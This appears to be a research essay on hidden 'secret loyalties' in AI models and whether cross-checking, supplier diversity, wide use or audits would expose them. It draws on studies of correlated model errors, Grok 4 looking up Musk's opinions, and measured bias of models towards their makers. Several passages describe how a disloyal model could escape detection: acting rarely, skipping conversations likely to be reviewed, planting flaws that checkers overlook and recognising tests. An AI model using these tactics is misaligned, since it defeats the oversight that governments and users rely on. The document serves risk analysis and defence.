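Two contractors may sell products that use the same model, and this isn't always clear from the company names. Vincent calls the version of Grok on GenAI.mil a product of Starshield AI, but other reports attribute Grok to xAI or to its owner, SpaceX. Someone counting suppliers by name could count one model family three times.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Two of them, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. This doesn't prove that they are the same model underneath, but a buyer who chose both for diversity would have got very little of it.

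Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could create the same problem. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* (2026), NVIDIA's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its open Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify. Inspection should help auditors, but if five contractors build their products on one open model, a loyalty in the original might survive in all five.

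Developers may also train their models on each other's outputs (distillation). *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues, who found that distillation, shared training text and similar alignment methods make different model families behave alike in ways that aren't obvious. The audit is about behaviour in general, and it is unclear whether distillation would pass on a loyalty that rarely shows in a model's outputs to another company's model.

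Even truly different models may run in the same data centres or reach their users through one platform, such as Palantir's Maven. Someone who controls a shared platform could change the data or instructions that every model on it receives, without tampering with any model's training.

Roslyn Layton, in a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, sees the Pentagon's mix of suppliers as a safeguard. Different companies provide the connections, the models, the chips and the deployment, so no single company owns "the full stack". She accepts that this makes the parts harder to integrate and coordinate. The mix stops one company from controlling everything, but companies that supply different layers can't replace one another. If an order passes through four companies' products and any of them could alter it, the government has to trust all four.

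Users can also undo supplier diversity by all choosing the best model. *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (The Indian Express, 2026) says Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military now relies more broadly on OpenAI's models, so some users may have moved from one favourite to another.

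Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave Vincent and other reporters a slightly different account. He said each model has strengths that suit particular missions. If he is right, the people on each mission may settle on one model. The department would then have a single supplier for each function without anyone having decided that it should.

### Whether models notice each other's mistakes

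Cross-checking works only if the checkers can detect what is wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's and 1 means that they always make mistakes together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

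Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

By this measure, the three models provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Among the frontier models tested, judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models, all from Google.

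Other evidence on whether a shared developer matters is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but that more accurate models also made similar errors when they had different developers and designs. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, which was not distinguishably different between models of the same family and other models.

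Forecasting is closer to what a military adviser might do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A general who asks three models how a crisis will develop may be getting something close to a single opinion.

All of these are honest mistakes, so they don't show that models would share a secret loyalty. A hard question or a gap in the training data can lead every model to the same wrong answer, but it won't make every model serve the same executive. If honest models nearly always agree, even when they are wrong, a disloyal model that departs from them might be easier to spot.

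But a disloyal model doesn't have to differ from the others in ways they would notice. If it adds a software flaw of a kind that all the checkers tend to overlook, there will be no disagreement to investigate. How often every checker fails at once matters most here, and average correlations are a poor guide to that. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that two groups of models can have the same accuracy and the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models fail together.

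Chen also measured shared failures, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That is only 17 problems out of 330, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. If faults were random, the other models would still be a pretty good check even at 8%. But a secretly loyal model wouldn't choose its faults at random, and if it could guess which ones the other models miss, they would give less protection than you would expect from the overall rate.

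The rule that analysts should read whatever any model picks has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the models had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably badly qualified, but the result suggests that adding more models doesn't guarantee that one of them will pick an unusual report.

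A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on many questions the majority outvoted a correct model.

A government could make its checkers more independent by including weaker models. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two kinds of model rarely made the same mistakes. But the open-weight judges were right only about two thirds of the time, and a majority vote of the whole group was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). This small loss of accuracy may be acceptable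 in a check whose main purpose is to catch a disloyal model.

### More suppliers, more ways in

Every extra developer brings more employees who could tamper with a model and more software to secure. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, consider whether Western countries should have a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. They note that having one project could improve security by leaving attackers fewer places to get in.

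A government with more suppliers may also examine each one less carefully. The Indian Express reports that newer AI suppliers said the military had cut the time needed to get onto its secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months. Some of the old delay was presumably vetting, though much of it may have been useless paperwork.

Suppose a single, heavily guarded developer could reduce the chance of a secret loyalty from 5% to 1%. If a principal needed any two of the four functions, that developer would be slightly safer than four ordinary ones (1% against 1.4%). If the principal needed three, the four ordinary developers would be about 20 times safer (0.048% against 1%). So the security argument for a single developer is serious if a principal needs only one or two functions.

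The security argument for a single project is weaker than it looks. A government with enough money might be able to guard three or four developers well, and a single project wouldn't necessarily employ fewer people. Better security also does more to keep out foreign spies than to restrain the head of the project, and company leaders are among the principals Banerjee worries about most.

### One clear leader, or one national project

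Models can check each other only if their abilities are fairly similar. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead as AI speeds up AI research. The leader's model might then be able to fool its rivals' models, as Agent-5 does in Kastner's scenario, and customers would want to use it for everything. Banerjee doesn't see an easy remedy, since antitrust law isn't really meant for a company that wins by having the best product.

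This hadn't happened by September 2026, when Michael said that the industry's leader changed every month, or perhaps every week. But competition in 2026 is weak evidence about a later period in which AI does most of the research. The lead could widen at about the time models become capable enough for a secret loyalty to be catastrophic.

A government could also deliberately create a single developer. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) that AI is too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalising the companies wouldn't require merging them. The state could own several developers and keep their staff and training separate, although one president might then have authority over all of them.

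Forethought thinks a single project would make secret loyalties more dangerous. The government and the military would depend on one provider, so a loyalty or a security flaw in its systems could reach everything they used. Outsiders would know far less than the project about how to create and detect loyalties. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might be disloyal too, and there would be no comparable developer to give a second opinion.

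A single project might reduce other risks by easing the race between companies, spending more on safety and protecting its models better against theft. According to Forethought's summary of their paper, Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

If a government centralises anyway, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and rules that stop any one official from controlling it. It also suggests letting several organisations sell access to the project's systems. That would make it harder for a small group to keep the best AI for itself, but it would do nothing to contain a secret loyalty, because they would all be selling the same model.

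## Whether wide use makes a hidden loyalty easier to discover

Deploying a secretly loyal AI in many organisations gives its principal more influence, but it also exposes the AI's work to more people who might notice something odd. If one of them can show others how to reproduce the odd behaviour, every copy of the model comes under suspicion at once, whereas a spy ring may survive the arrest of one member.

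Plots that need the widest use of AI may also be the hardest to keep secret, but this depends on how often the loyalty changes what the model does.

### How exposure adds up

Suppose that each conversation independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the loyalty, meaning that the user sees something strange, recognises it and tells other people. The chance that at least one of n conversations exposes it is:

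1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each conversation independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the loyalty, the chance of discovery is about 1% after 10,000 conversations, 63% after a million, and more than 99.99% after 10 million. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so on these assumptions a secret loyalty in a popular model would almost certainly be discovered within a day.

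The assumptions fail for a loyalty that stays inactive in ordinary use. Only conversations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour can expose it, so helping more people with recipes doesn't make discovery more likely. Suppose the model acts on its loyalty in 500 conversations, all in one military headquarters, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. The total chance of exposure is 39%, whether the model has 1,000 users elsewhere or 100 million. If it acts only 20 times, the chance falls to 2%.

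A model with a general loyalty could also leave alone the conversations that somebody was likely to check.

Wide use might still expose a mostly inactive loyalty by accident. Some users write novels about coups, and some run mock crises for students. A model that mistook either for a real situation could reveal its loyalty. A more capable model might avoid this mistake by acting only when it had access to something a novelist can't provide, such as a military command's real orders.

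The trade-off between reach and secrecy affects some plots much more than others. In Kastner's scenario, Agent-5 has to act in a huge number of conversations over many months. In Forethought's scenario, the military adviser has to lie only on the day of the coup, and exposure a few hours later may not matter.

Flaws that a secretly loyal AI puts in software can be discovered long after the conversation that produced them, because the code remains available for inspection. But in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical, the attackers used the flaws before anyone discovered the tampering.

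### How users caught Grok 4 consulting Musk

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday, 9 July 2025. By Friday, people were sharing examples of the model looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes hearing about it from the data scientist Jeremy Howard, at the end of a trail of posts by other users. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, bought a subscription for $22.50 and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt.

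Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok shows users its reasoning, so he could watch it search the web for Musk's stance and then search the social network X for Musk's posts about Israel and Gaza before it answered "Israel". When Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch saw similar searches when it asked about American immigration policy. But Grok didn't search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

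By 13 July, xAI had changed Grok's instructions and said that it was working on a fix to the model itself. On 15 July, six days after the model's release, xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

Much of the evidence suggests that Grok's behavior was accidental. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, told it to find sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the behavior arose because Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. The behavior was also inconsistent. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, a small change in wording, Grok wrote a long comparison of the arguments. Another user reported that Grok had searched for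 its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Such an erratic loyalty would be of little use to a principal, and it would be hard to keep secret if the model showed users its searches.

The computer scientist Talia Ringer offered another innocent explanation in the Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions*. Grok may have interpreted a question about what "you" support as asking what xAI's leadership supports.

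None of this rules out that someone at xAI intended the behaviour. Training can produce a tendency that isn't in any written instruction, and xAI hadn't published the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. A company that had implanted a loyalty would probably also call the behaviour an accident. But the public evidence doesn't show that anyone implanted one, and an accident explains the visible searches more easily than a plot does.

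The case supports the exposure calculation less than it might seem to. Willison found the behaviour on his first attempt, so the chance of exposure for that kind of question was far higher than one in a million. A dozen curious people could have found it without millions of other users. Finding it also depended on seeing Grok's searches. If xAI had hidden them, Willison would have seen only the word "Israel" and learned nothing about Musk.

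### A bias that one conversation can't reveal

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI models are lenient towards the companies that made them. They showed a later model, Grok 4.3, a blog post about Grok consulting Musk and asked how a user should treat xAI as a result. Grok 4.3 recommended no changes and called the behaviour a "transient reasoning quirk". The researchers picked this answer as an extreme example, so it isn't typical of Grok's answers.

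Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment. Their 25 prompts ranged from asking for a summary to asking whether the user should boycott the company. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness.

Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker than to other companies. They adjusted for the choice of prompt and judge. They also adjusted for some models being more favourable to every company and some stories being worse than others, which would have made raw scores misleading. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies.

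| Company | Estimated bias towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of bias is strong for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. If their models had no bias, a gap as large as the one measured would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google, and no sign that the judges favoured their own makers.

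Anthropic's score amounts to roughly 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Nobody could notice that in one conversation, since the same model's answers might vary by more between two attempts. Finke and Casper needed more than 4,600 answers from Anthropic's three models alone. So wide use didn't expose this bias by itself, but public access to the models mattered because it let outsiders run the experiment without anybody's permission.

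The newest models were the least biased at all four companies, but the improvement at OpenAI was negligible (0.031 for GPT-5.5, against 0.032 for the much older GPT-4o). Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models said they might be in a test, often because the story was too recent for them to know about. There were few negative stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so their results are less certain to hold for other news.

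Finke and Casper can't tell why the bias exists. A company might have trained it in deliberately, and there is a loose precedent for that. In February 2025, an xAI executive said somebody had changed Grok's instructions to make it ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The bias might also be a side effect, for example of training on text by employees who like their company. Or a model might have developed the aim of protecting its maker without anyone intending it.

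Even a deliberate bias of this kind would fall far short of a plan to seize power. The experiment measured how models talked about bad news and gave them no opportunity to help anyone take power. Protecting a company's reputation also isn't the same as serving its chief executive, and could give a model a reason to expose him if he were plotting a coup. Claude sometimes told users that Anthropic had made it and that they should treat its answer with suspicion, which a secretly loyal model would presumably avoid.

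The method is more relevant to attempts to shift public opinion. A model that argued for its principal in millions of conversations would produce the kind of average difference that Finke and Casper measured. Researchers could look for that difference while the model was still in use, though they would first have to think of testing for that principal. A model that acted on its loyalty only a few times would have almost no effect on any average.

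### Who can inspect classified use

On a classified network, an analyst who saw a model behave strangely couldn't post a screenshot and ask whether anyone else had seen the same thing. She could tell her security office but might never learn that someone at another agency had made a similar report. Independent researchers couldn't run thousands of prompts there either.

The developer may know just as little. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no "kill switch". Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was defending itself against the charge that it could interfere in military operations, but Judge Lin's findings in the California case broadly agree with its account.

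OpenAI negotiated a different arrangement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says that its classified models run only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety systems, including programs called classifiers that flag forbidden uses. OpenAI employees with security clearances also help the government, and cleared safety researchers are involved. The company says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, but it doesn't say how many conversations its staff can read. It was also defending a deal it had just signed. Its safeguards seem mainly designed to catch users who misuse the model, so they might miss a model that was deceiving its users.

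Whether giving the developer more access is safer depends on who the principal is. If a foreign agency has tampered with the model, OpenAI's staff might notice something that military users miss. But a principal who is the developer's chief executive might be able to weaken the systems that would detect the loyalty. Anthropic's arrangement prevents an executive from doing that, but he wouldn't need access if the loyalty was already in the model when the Pentagon installed it.

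The government is therefore the main inspector of its own classified systems, and it has some advantages. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. The military can also record every prompt on its network under the user's name and let cleared staff read any conversation, which would be a serious invasion of privacy on a public chatbot. Suppose a model acts on a hidden loyalty in 20 conversations. If reviewers read a random one in 100 transcripts, they have an 18% chance of reading at least one of the 20. If they read a random one in ten, the chance is 88%, but at either rate they would still have to recognise the loyalty in what they read.

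Nobody outside the government can say how close it comes to either figure. The Government Accountability Office found gaps in the Pentagon's monitoring, which is discouraging. OpenAI's contract refers to rigorous testing in realistic environments, but only for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so that testing may not cover a model that writes briefings for a general.

Public use could help protect classified use if both relied on the same model, because outside researchers could study the public version. But governments sometimes get their own versions, such as Claude Gov. A principal who could choose would probably put the loyalty only in the government's version, because its users, though fewer, would be much more useful to the principal.

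### Searching for likely principals

Auditors can look for a hidden loyalty before any user notices it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that small demonstrations of secret loyalties often escaped tests of outputs alone, even when the testers knew who the principal was. Inspecting the training data worked better. But a government that buys a model will rarely have that data, so this more promising approach is mostly available to the developer, whose leaders are among the suspects.

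Banerjee is more hopeful, because the list of plausible principals is short. With his 25 high-priority suspects and 200 realistic situations for each, an auditor would have 5,000 tests to run. Even his longest list, of 2,000 people, would need only 400,000 tests, which software could run without much trouble. Nobody could write a similar list of every aim that a misaligned AI might have. But the tests would have to be so convincing that the model acts as it would in real use, which gets harder as models improve at recognising tests.

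He also points out that the principal will often want to check that the training worked. This requires a way to make the AI reveal its loyalty, and investigators might find that method too.

Discovery would also harm some principals more than others. Banerjee expects that a researcher caught implanting a loyalty would be fired, prosecuted or shut out of every leading AI company, so investigators would have to catch each researcher only once. A researcher therefore has good reason to prefer a loyalty that acts rarely, which is the kind that ordinary users are least likely to expose. An intelligence service has less to lose, because its officers are hard to prosecute and it can try again at another company.
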